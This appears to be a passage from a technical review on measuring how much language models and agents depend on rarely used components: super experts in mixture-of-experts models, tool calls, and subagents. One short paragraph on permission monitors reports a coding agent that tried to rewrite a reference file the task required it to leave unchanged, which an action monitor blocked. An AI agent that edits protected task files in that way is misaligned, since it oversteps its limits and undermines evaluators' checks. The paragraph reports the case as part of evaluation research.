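On the first token of a text, Qwen's router gives the super experts exceptionally high scores, while on other tokens it spreads its scores more evenly. Each super expert then adds an extreme value to the first token's running total, a vector of 2,048 numbers. All three add to the same entry, number 940, through one unusually large weight in each expert's last matrix. Deleting only those three weights made the model repeat itself.

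Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. Layers only add to the running total, so an extreme value stays until a later layer adds its opposite. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* follows the process in Llama 2 7B and Qwen3 8B, which have ordinary feed-forward networks instead of experts. One or two early layers write the extreme values. The middle layers typically add amounts 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the same entries, and a few late layers cancel the extreme values.

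In the middle layers, normalisation makes the first token's vector almost constant. Before each step, the transformer divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries. Suppose one of 2,048 entries is 1,000 and the rest are 1. The root mean square is about 22, so the large entry becomes 45 and the others become 0.045. If the others had been 2, they would become 0.09 and the large entry would still become 45. Because the token's original content hardly affects the result, attention heads receive nearly the same input at the first position of every text. Training can then turn that position into an attention sink by giving this input a suitable key and a near-zero value vector.

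Removing all three super experts eliminated the massive activations and cut attention on the first token by roughly 90% across the layers. In *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026) deleted only the extreme entry from expert 68's output at the first three positions, and the sink lost two thirds of its attention from layer 3 onwards. A random change of the same size moved much less attention, so the effect comes from that entry and not just from disturbing the vector.

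Through this mechanism, removing a super expert damages predictions at many tokens where the expert never ran, because those tokens have lost their sink. If each token is a case, most of the harm therefore falls in the identity's term for a, the average effect in idle cases, which usage logs do not measure. A score that estimates u·e omits this harm, even if e is measured carefully. The audit by Engmann and colleagues could not detect it either, because they removed an expert at one position and looked only at the prediction made there.

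### The detection rule

Su and colleagues identify super experts by the size of their outputs. For each expert e in layer l, they record a(l, e), the largest absolute value in its output over a sample of text. An expert is a super expert if it meets three conditions:

- a(l, e) is above the 99.5th percentile of all experts in the model.
- a(l, e) is more than a tenth of the largest value for any expert.
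- Layer l is one of the layers in which massive activations form.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the three largest values on web text were 744, 540 and 430. The fourth was 63.5, below the cutoff of 74.4. The rule picks out the same three experts in the base model and three further-trained versions, and using other text, such as Chinese, mathematics or code, makes little difference.

The condition on layers is necessary because some experts near the end of the model also have extreme outputs, but these come too late to create sinks for earlier layers. Removing three of these experts from Qwen's last layer raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71.

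Not every mixture-of-experts model has super experts. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) confirmed the two that Su and colleagues had found in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but found none in OLMoE or in Moonlight, whose expert layout is similar to DeepSeek-V2-Lite's. A looser version of the rule flagged one expert in OLMoE, but removing it had no measurable effect on accuracy.

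### How large the dependence looks

Su and colleagues removed super experts by skipping them whenever the router selected them. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen experts from the same layers. The scores in the first three rows are averages over nine general tests, and those in the last two are averages over five harder tests of science, mathematics and programming.

| Model | Super experts removed | Score before | Score after | Score after random removal | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
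|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, answering directly | 3 of 6,144 | 70.22 | 55.00 | 70.21 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 of 1,782 | 60.27 | 43.90 | 60.18 | 6.31 | 10.75 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 of 256 | 67.84 | 49.38 | 67.68 | 3.84 | 6.23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, reasoning first | 3 of 6,144 | 69.37 | 4.02 | 68.97 | 8.70 | 59.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10 of 15,677 | 75.64 | 1.81 | 75.51 | 3.33 | 5.18 |

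How much a model appears to depend on these experts varies greatly with the outcome measured. For DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the rise in perplexity corresponds to a fall of about 36% in the typical probability of the next token. But its score on MATH-500 fell from 97.6% to 4.0%, and it solved no problems from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Someone who measured only perplexity might conclude that the model was worse but still usable.

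Removing the three experts from Qwen also lowered some test scores much more than others. When the model answered directly, its score fell only from 79.50 to 76.05 on ARC-Easy, a set of simple multiple-choice science questions, but from 89.61 to 42.38 on the word problems of GSM8K. When the model reasoned first, its MATH-500 score fell from 88.0 to 1.4.

This is probably partly because errors accumulate when a model writes long answers. A perplexity test supplies the correct text before each prediction, so a mistake on one token cannot affect later ones. When the model generates text, each mistake becomes part of its input. Suppose, for illustration, that removing an expert adds a 0.1% chance per token of the text going irrecoverably wrong. The removal would then ruin about 0.1% of one-token answers but more than 99% of 5,000-token solutions.

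The DeepSeek-R1 result is weaker evidence about rarely used experts than it first appears, because five of the ten experts that Su and colleagues list for it are shared experts, which bypass the router and run on every token. The random controls would almost always have consisted of experts that run only occasionally. The published results do not show how much of the damage came from the five routed experts and how much from the five shared ones. Qwen and Mixtral have no shared experts, so their results do not have this problem.

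In their replication on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Ali and colleagues used a milder form of removal that let the router choose a substitute for each missing expert. Removing the super experts still left average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests 8.86 points lower than removing two random experts from the same layers. In the same model, a good pruning method that deleted half of all the routed experts lowered accuracy by only 5.96 points. Removing one super expert, number 54 in layer 3, lowered accuracy by 5.17 points but raised perplexity only from 9.45 to 9.76, so perplexity alone would have been a poor indicator of the damage.

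### Measuring how often the router selects them

Su and colleagues showed that models depend on super experts but did not report how often the router selects each one. Aleksandrov and colleagues measured both dependence and selection frequency in a study of how different prompts change what happens inside a model. The task was to label online comments as toxic, obscene, threatening, insulting or an attack on someone's identity, with any number of labels per comment.

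The researchers adapted Qwen3-30B-A3B to the task in three ways without changing its weights. One method rewrites the instructions. Prompt tuning places learned vectors, called virtual tokens, in front of the text. Prefix tuning adds learned keys and values to the attention in every layer. They tried prompt tuning and prefix tuning with 100, 200 and 500 learned vectors.

Qwen runs eight of its 128 experts on each token, so an even share is 6.25% of tokens. Its super experts received between 0.1 and 1.3 times that share, or roughly 0.6% to 8% of tokens. Unadapted inputs averaged 153 tokens, so at the lowest rate a super expert ran on about one token per comment.

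For each adapted version, the researchers then counted expert use on 500 comments and removed the least-used half of the experts in every layer. The removed experts had received 2% to 12% of the selections. The table shows F1 on 2,000 other comments. A model that gives no readable answers scores 0.330, because about a third of the comments have no labels and an unreadable answer counts as "no labels".

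| Version of Qwen | F1 intact | F1 without the least-used half | Super experts removed | Unreadable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted | 0.466 | 0.575 | 2 | 0% |
| Rewritten instructions | 0.728 | 0.728 | 1 | 0% |
| Prompt tuning, 100 | 0.833 | 0.814 | 1 | 0% |
| Prompt tuning, 200 | 0.816 | 0.330 | 2 | 100% |
| Prompt tuning, 500 | 0.828 | 0.812 | 1 | 0% |
| Prefix tuning, 100 | 0.836 | 0.815 | 1 | 0% |
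| Prefix tuning, 200 | 0.802 | 0.611 | 2 | 0% |
| Prefix tuning, 500 | 0.805 | 0.330 | 3 | 100% |

Aleksandrov and colleagues built new masks for the two versions that collapsed, removing the same number of experts but keeping all three super experts. F1 recovered to 0.803 for prompt tuning with 200 virtual tokens and to 0.768 for prefix tuning with 500. The two versions had therefore collapsed because they lost particular experts, not because they lost half of their experts.

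They also removed the least-used three quarters of the experts. Across both levels of pruning, five masks removed all three super experts, and each time every answer was unreadable. Four of those masks were at the higher level and are weaker evidence, because losing three quarters of the experts did serious damage even when some super experts remained. A cleaner test removed only the three super experts. Seven of the eight versions then scored 0.328, the score for a model with no readable answers on that test's slightly different set of comments. The eighth, prompt tuning with 100 virtual tokens, scored 0.409.

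The number of super experts removed does not fully predict the damage. In every version that lost just one, it was expert 68, and none of these versions' scores fell by more than 0.021. This suggests that the other two super experts can create a sufficient sink without it. Among the three versions that lost both expert 68 and expert 92, one collapsed, one lost 0.191, and the unadapted model's score rose. The score rose partly because F1 gives credit for partly correct answers; the share of comments with exactly the right labels fell from 21.1% to 16.7%.

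### Heavily used super experts that matter less

In gpt-oss-20b, the detection rule picks out expert 5 in layer 6 and expert 5 in layer 17. Their largest outputs are 43,008 and 54,272, far above anything in Qwen. Each also runs on more than a third of tokens, at 2.9 and 3.0 times an even share. Yet removing both did little harm on the comment task. The unadapted model's F1 rose from 0.631 to 0.660, and the largest drop in any adapted version was from 0.784 to 0.726.

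The likely reason is the learned sink in each of gpt-oss's attention heads, which can take up the unneeded attention instead. In the layers that can attend to the whole text, the first position received 12.5% of the attention on average in the intact model and 1.1% after the removal. Of the 11.4 percentage points it lost, 5.0 went to the learned sinks and the rest to other tokens. How a model's attention layers work can therefore determine whether this kind of expert is indispensable or nearly dispensable, and one could not tell which from a routing count or the size of the expert's output.

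gpt-oss may also need the two experts for more than the comment task reveals. The model answers that task with a few labels, and in DeepSeek-R1, one outcome worsened only mildly while another collapsed. Aleksandrov and colleagues limit their conclusion to the task and text they tested.

Adaptation can also change whether the same model depends on its super experts. Two versions of Qwen with 500 learned prefix vectors differed only in the learning rate used in training, and both reached an F1 of 0.807. The version trained at the higher rate had no massive activations and no attention sink, and removing its super experts lowered its F1 only to 0.803. The other version still had a super expert with a large output. The learning rate alone did not determine the outcome, because two more training runs at the higher rate left all three super experts with large outputs.

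A version of the model that no longer needs its super experts for one task may be much worse at other tasks. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the version without a sink had a perplexity of 275, compared with 6.97 for the unadapted model and 34 for the version trained at the lower rate. Most of the increase came from the prefix vectors in the first six layers. Deleting them brought perplexity down to about 9 and left F1 at about 0.76.

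Model developers may reduce the dependence by design. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that the developers of LongCat-Flash added a penalty during training to suppress massive activations. Gates on attention outputs also shrink these activations, but some newer models with gates still have them. Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, studied models that alternate full attention with a less compute-intensive form that stores a fixed-size summary of the text. In 12 public models, including versions of Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, massive activations grew just before the full-attention layers. In six small research models, deleting the four largest entries at the input to each full-attention layer cut average accuracy by 21.9% to 63.6%. The result suggests that the mechanism persists in newer designs, but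 it does not identify which components produce the extreme values, because the researchers removed activations rather than experts.

### What a low count predicts

Four versions of Qwen lost at most 0.021 of their F1 when the least-used half of their experts (3,072 of 6,144) was removed, so most rarely used experts were dispensable for the task. But the three super experts had similarly low counts, and in gpt-oss two experts with high counts mattered little. Neither high nor low usage is therefore evidence that an expert is a super expert.

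Removing a single rarely selected expert can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Ali and colleagues pruned half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts using each of eight scores in turn. Only frequency led them to delete expert 54 in layer 3, and pruning by frequency left average accuracy about six points lower than a method that also considers how much an expert's output varies. Restoring that expert while keeping the rest of the frequency ranking recovered 5.46 points (91% of the gap) with one sample of calibration text and 5.28 points (83%) with another.

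Super experts do not explain every failure of frequency pruning. OLMoE has no super experts, yet frequency pruning did even worse there, trailing the same method by 7.6 points. In gpt-oss, the version with 100 virtual tokens fell from 0.788 to 0.502 after losing its least-used half of experts, although both super experts remained. Protecting experts with extreme outputs would not have helped in either case. Ali and colleagues also compared two ways of choosing which half of OLMoE's experts to delete. The two choices differed in only about 30 experts, but one lowered scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, to the level of guessing. Fourteen of the experts responsible appeared in both calibration samples, and their outputs were of ordinary size.

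## Tool calls in AI agents

A log of tool calls contains more detail than a count of how often a router selects each expert. Each entry usually gives the tool's name, the arguments the model wrote and the tool's output. A reader can see what the agent did, but not whether it used the output, whether it would have given the same answer without the call, or whether having the tool available had already changed its plan.

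### What happens to the result

*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested whether models use what a tool returns, on 750 tasks in fields such as finance and medicine. The tool always returned a value that contradicted what a model would probably remember, so Soni could tell from the answer whether the model had used the result. Seventeen of the 19 models ignored the result on fewer than 6% of tasks. The other two, from the older Llama 3.1 family, ignored it on 11% and 30%.

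Agents that search documents may be less careful. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) cites work by Roh and Han in which such agents often answered without reading the passages they had retrieved. Accuracy rose when the surrounding software rejected those answers. Roh and Han could see the problem in the logs, presumably because opening a passage was a separate call. If a tool returns the whole passage at once, the log looks the same whether or not the model uses it.

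An agent can also use a result without needing it. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, define the value of a call as

P(correct answer if the call runs) − P(correct answer if it is skipped),

and point out that a log contains only one of the two continuations. As an approximation, they asked an agent that answers questions about images for its best answer immediately before and after each of 15,782 calls. The call turned a wrong answer into a right one 11.8% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 9.9% of the time. In the other 78.3% of cases, the answer stayed the same. The average call therefore raised the chance of a correct answer by only 1.9 percentage points, because the help and the harm nearly cancelled out.

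This comparison misses calls that help later, for example by locating an object that a later call enlarges. But when Liu and colleagues added a small classifier that skipped calls unlikely to help, the agent made 1.02 calls per question instead of 2.73, with little change in average accuracy. They also studied how a call can do harm by inserting a false report that an object in the picture was absent. The model's probability of answering that the object was visible was then 0.14, compared with 0.99 after a true report.

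Guo and colleagues took tools away from two agents, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, which write code to crop or process images. For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of two versions without tools also succeeded, and for Thyme the figure was 96.0%. Counting a success by either version makes the overlap look larger, but DeepEyesV2 with tools forbidden still got about 85% right alone on the questions where it had called a tool and answered correctly. Across all the questions where it called a tool, tools corrected 9.3% of its answers and turned 9.4% from right to wrong.

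The researchers then edited recorded runs to separate the effect of a call from the effect of its result. When they kept DeepEyesV2's code but blanked the output, the edited runs matched the originals in correctness on 90.0% of questions about photographs of everyday scenes and similar images. When they kept the output but deleted the code, the match was 82.8%, about the same as when they forbade tools (82.9%). Writing the code apparently affected this agent's answers more than seeing the result did. Thyme matched its original runs on about 99% of these questions after either edit.

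Other agents make a similar number of calls but depend heavily on them. *Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) tested one model with and without tools on 305 questions from a search benchmark. Accuracy was 4.3% without tools and 33.4% with them, at an average of 1.98 calls per question. The tools corrected 94 wrong answers and made five correct ones wrong. These tools probably help more because a search can return facts the model doesn't have, whereas a cropped image contains only what was already in the picture. *ReVision* (2026) likewise found that search, web pages and Python raised a much larger model's accuracy on all six benchmarks, although they also turned some correct answers into wrong ones.

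### The effect of having a tool available

In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, an unneeded tool ruined most answers although the model rarely called it. This is an extreme case of influence that a call count misses. Babu and Iyer (2026) describe a milder case in *ToolChoiceConfusion*, where a user asks an agent to move tomorrow's dentist appointment. Tools for creating, updating and deleting events are all related to the request, but only the search tool is useful at first, because the update needs an event ID that the search returns. An agent that can see all of these tools may call the wrong one, or call the right one too early.

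Babu and Iyer's remedy is to show the agent only the tool it needs next, which their program determines from a description of what each tool requires and produces. On 102 invented office tasks, this reduced the number of visible tools from 100 to one per step and the number of tokens by about 90%. The test is better evidence about token use than about the agents' judgement, because a model that can see only one tool has almost no choice to make. It also used simulated tools whose requirements were known exactly.

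### Calls without need

Some models call tools they don't need far more often than others. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 environments at three levels of difficulty. An easy task might be adding 20 and 20, and a hard one multiplying numbers in the billions. Without tools, six Qwen3 and Llama models solved on average 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones. With tools available and no instructions about when to use them, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Some of those calls were presumably necessary, since the models failed about three in ten easy tasks without tools, but many could not have been.

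Soni found much less overuse than When2Tool did. On 250 control questions that needed no tool, 17 of the 19 models called one at most 1.61% of the time. The other two, both Llama 3.1 models, called one 78% and 98% of the time. Soni's prompt told the models when to answer directly, which probably explains part of the difference from When2Tool. Most of the models also came from other families. All 19 models failed to call a tool on at least 11.8% of the tasks that required one, so a low call count can mean that an agent didn't use a tool it needed.

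Sun and colleagues tried to remove only the unnecessary calls. For each training task, they made the model answer without tools and recorded whether it failed. They then trained a simple classifier to predict failure from the model's internal activations just before it began its answer. On new tasks, their program used the prediction to choose the first sentence of the model's reply, which stated either that the model could solve the task directly or that it needed a tool. This reduced calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The table compares this method with telling the models to use fewer tools, with results averaged over the six models.

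| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy, all tasks | Change in accuracy, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to use tools sparingly | −0.46 | −8.4 | −11.1 |
| Instruction not to use tools | −0.71 | −28.7 | −41.4 |
| Prediction from internal activations | −0.48 | −1.7 | −0.8 |

The instruction to use tools sparingly removed almost as many calls as the classifier but reduced accuracy five times as much. The number of calls an agent loses is therefore a poor guide to how much accuracy it loses, because calls to the same tool differ so much in value. The classifier could distinguish more valuable calls from less valuable ones because its training data came from an intervention in which the model had to answer without tools. It had also trained on the same kinds of task, and the researchers had designed only the medium tasks to be borderline. The method still cut calls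 by up to 56% without loss of accuracy on a separate set of web-search tests.

Some tool calls are unnecessary only in hindsight. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a Qwen model that ran Python code to check what it had already worked out. Suppose a model's reasoning is wrong on 5% of tasks and such a check always catches the error. Then 95% of the calls change nothing, and a before-and-after comparison would class them as useless. But removing the tool would lower accuracy by five points, and the model could not skip the useless calls without knowing in advance which tasks it had got wrong.

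### Removing tools from a software agent

Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, directly compared how often agents called tools with the effects of removing those tools. The agents had to repair faulty software in 25 tasks, with three tools for reading background information: system logs, developers' tickets and a team chat. The researchers define the marginal utility of a call as the change it makes in the chance of solving the task. They had another model, GPT-5.4, judge whether each call had raised this chance, rather than measuring it.

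| Tool | Calls by GPT-5.3-Codex | Judged useful | Calls by Gemini 3.1 Pro | Judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 79 | 52 | 47 | 26 |
| Tickets | 76 | 23 | 34 | 3 |
| Chat | 49 | 7 | 23 | 3 |

GPT-5.3-Codex solved 8 of the 25 tasks with all three tools, 9 without the ticket and chat tools, and 6 without any of the three. Gemini solved 9, 9 and 5 under the same conditions. GPT-5.3-Codex had called the ticket and chat tools 125 times in total, yet did no worse without them.

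Both models called the log tool most, and it was the only tool whose removal seemed to matter, so the call counts were not entirely misleading. But GPT-5.3-Codex called it just 79 times, compared with 76 for the next most used tool, and that gap was too small to show that one was useful and the other dispensable. The judge's labels distinguished the two tools much better.

The sample is too small to settle the matter. The number of solved tasks fell from 9 to 6, and even if only three tasks had a different result, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. The researchers ran each set of tasks twice and got the same totals, which is some reassurance about random variation between runs but doesn't make the 25 tasks more representative. Both researchers work for Foam, the company that funded the study, and they had predicted which tool would prove useful.

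The researchers removed the log tool only after the other two were gone, so its effect in the full system is unknown. They removed the ticket and chat tools together, so one could have helped the agent while the other hurt it. They left the editing and command tools in place because the agent could not have done the work without them. They give no call counts for those tools, on which the agent presumably depended most.

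The rule for scoring a whole tool also penalises tools that an agent uses with little success until one call is decisive. It subtracts the number of calls judged not useful from the number judged useful, and treats the tool as useful only if the result is positive. A tool that solved the task on its tenth call, after nine calls judged not useful, would score −8.

### Shapley values for tools

Removing tools in a single order can hide what they contribute in other combinations. *AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) therefore estimates a Shapley value for each tool, which is its average contribution over all orders of adding the tools. The procedure first runs the agent with all the tools to get a reference answer. It then runs the agent without each tool in turn, and with a random sample of other combinations. Eight tools have 256 possible combinations, and Horovicz's usual setting runs about 130 of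 them. Each combination's score is the similarity between its answer and the reference answer, measured by converting both texts to vectors and finding the angle between them.

Horovicz tested the method with GPT-4o-mini on simple requests, such as a sum or a stock price. With four irrelevant tools added, the expected tool had an average value of 0.53, compared with 0.07 for the irrelevant ones. The expected tool ranked first on six of seven prompts. Repeated estimates agreed closely.

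But similarity to the reference answer does not measure correctness. If a calculator correctly returns 33 and the model without it writes 34, the two sentences may be almost identical as text, so the calculator gets a low value. If a faulty tool replaces a right answer with a wrong one that is worded completely differently, removing the tool changes the text a lot, so it gets a high value even though it made the answer wrong. Horovicz's main check does not address this problem, because it uses the same text similarity to show that removing the top-ranked tool changes the answer much more than removing the bottom-ranked one (0.67 against 0.05). A score based on whether the answer is correct would avoid the problem, at least for tasks with a known answer.

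### An exact study of an agent's parts

Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, did score answers for correctness. The agent had only five optional parts, so Liu could test all 32 combinations rather than a sample. Tool use let the agent search for information, and the other four parts were prompt instructions to plan, keep notes (memory), reason in a set format and reflect after each step. Liu ran each combination with Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several articles. The last column of the table gives results for GSM8K word problems.

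| Part | Shapley value, HotpotQA (F1) | Shapley value, GSM8K (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | +0.177 | +0.194 |
| Structured reasoning | +0.028 | +0.023 |
| Reflection | +0.004 | +0.065 |
| Memory | −0.016 | +0.015 |
| Planning | −0.029 | −0.057 |

The four instructions are in the prompt on every run, so a usage count could not rank them, but some raise scores and others lower them. Planning lowered the HotpotQA score on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.055 to −0.003. In ten repeated runs, the agent with tools alone scored 0.233 and the agent with all five parts scored 0.177.

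The large value for tool use is partly an artefact, because the tool instructions also included the command for submitting an answer. Agents without them had no proper way to finish. On GSM8K, the five values add up to 0.240, which is the full agent's entire score, so an agent with none of the parts must have scored zero, even though Llama-3.1-8B can solve some word problems without a search tool. The +0.177 and +0.194 therefore combine the benefit of the tools with the benefit of being able to submit an answer.

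The study also illustrates why a Shapley value poorly predicts the effect of removing a component. On GSM8K, planning has a value of −0.057, but removing it from the full agent raised accuracy from 24% to 42%. The same instruction could help or hurt depending on the rest of the prompt. On HotpotQA, adding structured reasoning to tool use alone lowered the score by about 0.07, but adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised it by 0.09. These results come from single runs of 100 questions, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

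Extra parts may not lower scores for stronger models as they do for weaker ones. With Claude Haiku 4.5, tool use alone scored 0.396 on HotpotQA and the full agent scored 0.398, so the additional instructions did no harm but barely helped.

### Tools as a training aid

A tool can affect an agent that has almost stopped using it. In *Diversity Over Frequency*, Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) trained an agent to answer questions about the positions of objects in photographs, rewarding it for correct answers. The agent could zoom in on part of the picture, and did so in about 20% of attempts at the start of training and about 2% by the end. They repeated the training with the tool banned, with a bonus for correct answers that used it, and with an added incentive for varied output.

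| Training | Tool use at the end | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 59.2% |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% |
| Bonus for using the tool | 100% | 59.9% |
| Incentive for varied output | 3% | 62.9% |
| Incentive for varied output, tool banned | 0% | 57.8% |

The ordinary agent finished 1.1 points above the one that trained without the tool. Kim and colleagues compare the tool to scaffolding, which helps during construction and then comes down. The 1.1-point gap alone is weak evidence for this. Chance differences between training runs could explain the whole gap, and so could the tool calls if the agent still zoomed in on 2% of the test questions. The comparison with the incentive for varied output is much stronger evidence, because the gap was 5.1 points, too large for tool use on about 3% of questions to explain.

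All of these agents started from a model that had already learned to use the zoom tool, so even the banned version had some experience with it. The experiment therefore measures dependence on having the tool during the last stage of training. Removing the tool from the finished model would answer a different question, as it would for the specialised attention heads that Aoyama and Wilcox studied. The usage count can also be a poor measure of dependence, since the bonus raised tool use from 2% to 100% of attempts but accuracy by only 0.7 points.

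### Tools that agents seldom need

The restoring tool in the invented office example had a small u and a very large e. Real agents have tools that look similar. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) describes one that returns an agent to an earlier state when its current approach is no longer worth continuing. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) deals with actions that succeed even though the agent receives an error message. The software checks whether the action took effect before the agent retries, which can prevent a duplicate. The paper reports that this check improves reliability.

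There do not yet seem to be published measurements showing that an agent performs much worse without a tool it rarely calls. It is plausible that agents depend on such tools, but the evidence is much weaker than the evidence that models depend on rarely selected experts.

For permission checks, the number of actions blocked is more informative than the number reviewed. In *AgentRewind* (2026), a monitor reviews each action before it runs. In one example, it stopped a coding agent from rewriting a reference file that the task required the agent to leave unchanged. A monitor like this runs all the time but may seldom block anything, so the number of reviews is almost no indication of its value. The number of blocks is an imperfect measure too, because some blocked actions may have been harmless.

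Ordinary benchmarks are also too small to measure rare needs. If a tool matters on one task in 1,000, a test of 25 tasks has a 97.5% chance of containing no such task, and a test needs about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Evaluators can measure e with fewer tasks by creating the situation deliberately, for instance by making an action return a false error, and comparing results with and without the tool. They can then take u from a log of ordinary work and estimate the loss from those cases as u·e.

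That estimate still omits *a*, which may not be small for these tools. The rollback system adds a reminder about the tool to every step, while the prompt for the comparison agents doesn't mention rollback at all. Any difference between the two could therefore come partly from the reminder, even on tasks where the agent never rolls back.

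## Subagents in multi-agent systems

When several agents share a task, we can use the transcript to measure each agent's activity in at least three ways: by counting the times it runs (turns), the messages it sends to other agents, or the tokens it reads and writes. An agent can rank high on one measure and low on another. For example, an agent that reviews code might read thousands of tokens and then send one message containing the word "rejected". High activity can also be a sign of trouble, because an agent that keeps failing takes more turns than one that succeeds on its first try.

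In *Agents that Matter*, Lu and colleagues measured what such teams depend on. They built teams of four to six agents, all running on GPT-5.4, and recorded the share of tasks each team solved on four benchmarks: PlanCraft (crafting puzzles based on Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks such as scheduling meetings), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions about a fixed collection of documents), and LiveCodeBench (competitive programming problems).

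The teams used four communication structures. In the independent structure, the agents don't communicate. In the decentralized structure, every agent shares its findings with all the others between rounds of work. In the centralized structure, an orchestrator assigns subtasks, exchanges messages with each worker and writes the final answer, while the workers can't contact each other. The hybrid structure has an orchestrator but also lets workers contact each other directly.

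### Four interventions on an agent

The researchers intervened on each agent in four ways:

- Removal takes the agent out, and the rest of the team does the task without it.
- Imagined removal changes nothing in the team. A judge model reads the transcript of a normal run and predicts whether the team would still have succeeded without the agent.
- Model replacement keeps the agent's role, prompt and tools but runs it on a different model, gpt-oss-120b.
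- Prompt rewriting keeps the model but gives the agent new instructions, which an optimization program developed on separate tasks.

Only removing a subagent measures how much the system depends on the subagent as a whole. Replacing its model measures how much the system depends on that model, and rewriting its instructions measures how much better the subagent could do with different ones.

Lu and colleagues calculated 80 Shapley values for removal, one for each agent in each team. Removing the agent lowered success in 91% of these cases and never raised it by more than 1.7 percentage points. In every team with an orchestrator, removing the orchestrator lowered success the most, by 16 to 34 points. In the two programming teams without an orchestrator, removing the agent that writes the code lowered success by 62 and 64 points.

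Turn counts would have been useless for ranking the workers, because each worker in a communicating team took exactly three steps per round, at least in the configuration that an earlier version of the paper describes. The workers' tools were a better guide. In PlanCraft, the team depended most on the two workers that could perform every crafting action, while another worker could only look up recipes. A reader of the tool list could have guessed much of this ranking without removing any workers.

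The 91% figure overstates how indispensable the agents are in a full team, because a Shapley value also averages over small teams, in which each member matters more. The researchers removed the agent that seemed easiest to spare from each full team and tested the smaller teams on 200 new tasks. Success stayed the same or rose in 12 of the 16 combinations of benchmark and structure, and token use fell by up to a third. In teams built on weaker models, removing one agent raised success in 83% of the combinations, by an average of 6.4 points.

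Replacing an agent's model usually affected success much less than removing the agent. The median change was 1.2 points in either direction, compared with 2.6 points for removal, and replacement raised success in 46% of cases. The code-writing agent was an exception, since replacing its model lowered success in all four structures. The effects of replacement can accumulate. Replacing every agent's model lowered success by 18% to 22% in two of the teams.

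These figures also depend on the replacement model. In a test with five smaller models, the ranking of agents varied with the replacement, especially near the bottom. The smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, produced almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent's model with it was practically the same as removing the agent.

The effect of removing an agent was a poor guide to which prompts to improve. Removing the code-writing agent was disastrous, but giving it a better prompt added only two or three points. On WorkBench, rewriting only the prompt of the agent ranked highest for prompt rewriting raised success by 11 points. Choosing the agent by the effect of removal instead raised it by 4 points, and rewriting all the prompts raised it by 18.

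### Asking a judge to imagine the removal

Imagined removal is attractive because it is cheap. Testing every combination of agents on PlanCraft cost about $27 with a judge and $705 with real removals. The judge also has much more information than an activity count provides, since it reads everything the agents wrote.

Even so, the judges' predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of PlanCraft cases, while random guessing would be wrong in 50%. Most errors were predictions of success for teams that failed. GPT-5.4 was no more accurate than the smaller GPT-5-mini and overestimated success by more. Standard techniques for improving judges did not consistently help.

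One possible explanation is that the remaining agents' messages already contain what they learned from the agent the judge should ignore. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 also judged the independent teams badly, and their members never communicate. The judges were better at ranking combinations of agents than at estimating how often each would succeed. In centralized teams, the rank correlation between their estimates and the real results was 0.67 to 0.80. In hybrid teams it was close to zero, so even their ranking was unreliable.

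### One agent at a time

Exact Shapley values for six agents require testing up to 64 combinations, while leave-one-out requires seven. Lu and colleagues compared the two methods' rankings by rank correlation, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.82 for removal, 0.77 for prompt rewriting, 0.70 for imagined removal and 0.63 for model replacement.

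For removal, the agreement was weakest on WorkBench in the teams without an orchestrator, at 0.50 in the independent team and 0.10 in the decentralized one, compared with 0.90 in the centralized team. Two of the five WorkBench agents have the same tools, for email and customer records, so leave-one-out gives both of them too little credit, as it does for backup heads in GPT-2 small. Lu and colleagues offer the broader explanation that success levels off before the team is complete, which makes the workers' individual effects hard to tell apart.

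The disagreements made little practical difference. The researchers intervened on the agents one after another in ranked order and averaged the team's success over all the steps. The average was only 0.004 lower with the leave-one-out ranking than with the Shapley ranking, where a typical value was 0.38. Leave-one-out was therefore almost as good for choosing which agents to change in these small teams, but it could do worse in a team with many interchangeable agents.

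### Ranking agents by tokens

Anyone who pays for a team of agents already has its token counts. The earlier version of *Agents that Matter* tests whether these counts show which agents a team can do without. The test used MetaGPT, whose agents act as the product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester of a software company. Running on GPT-4o-mini, the team solved 62% of a set of Python exercises.

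When Lu and colleagues removed three agents chosen by token usage, the remaining agents solved only 39% of tasks. One of the three was the architect, and in a leave-one-out test the full team had scored 16 percentage points higher with the architect's original model than with a substitute. Removing the three agents reduced token use only from 1.55 million to 1.30 million, as one would expect if they were the least active.

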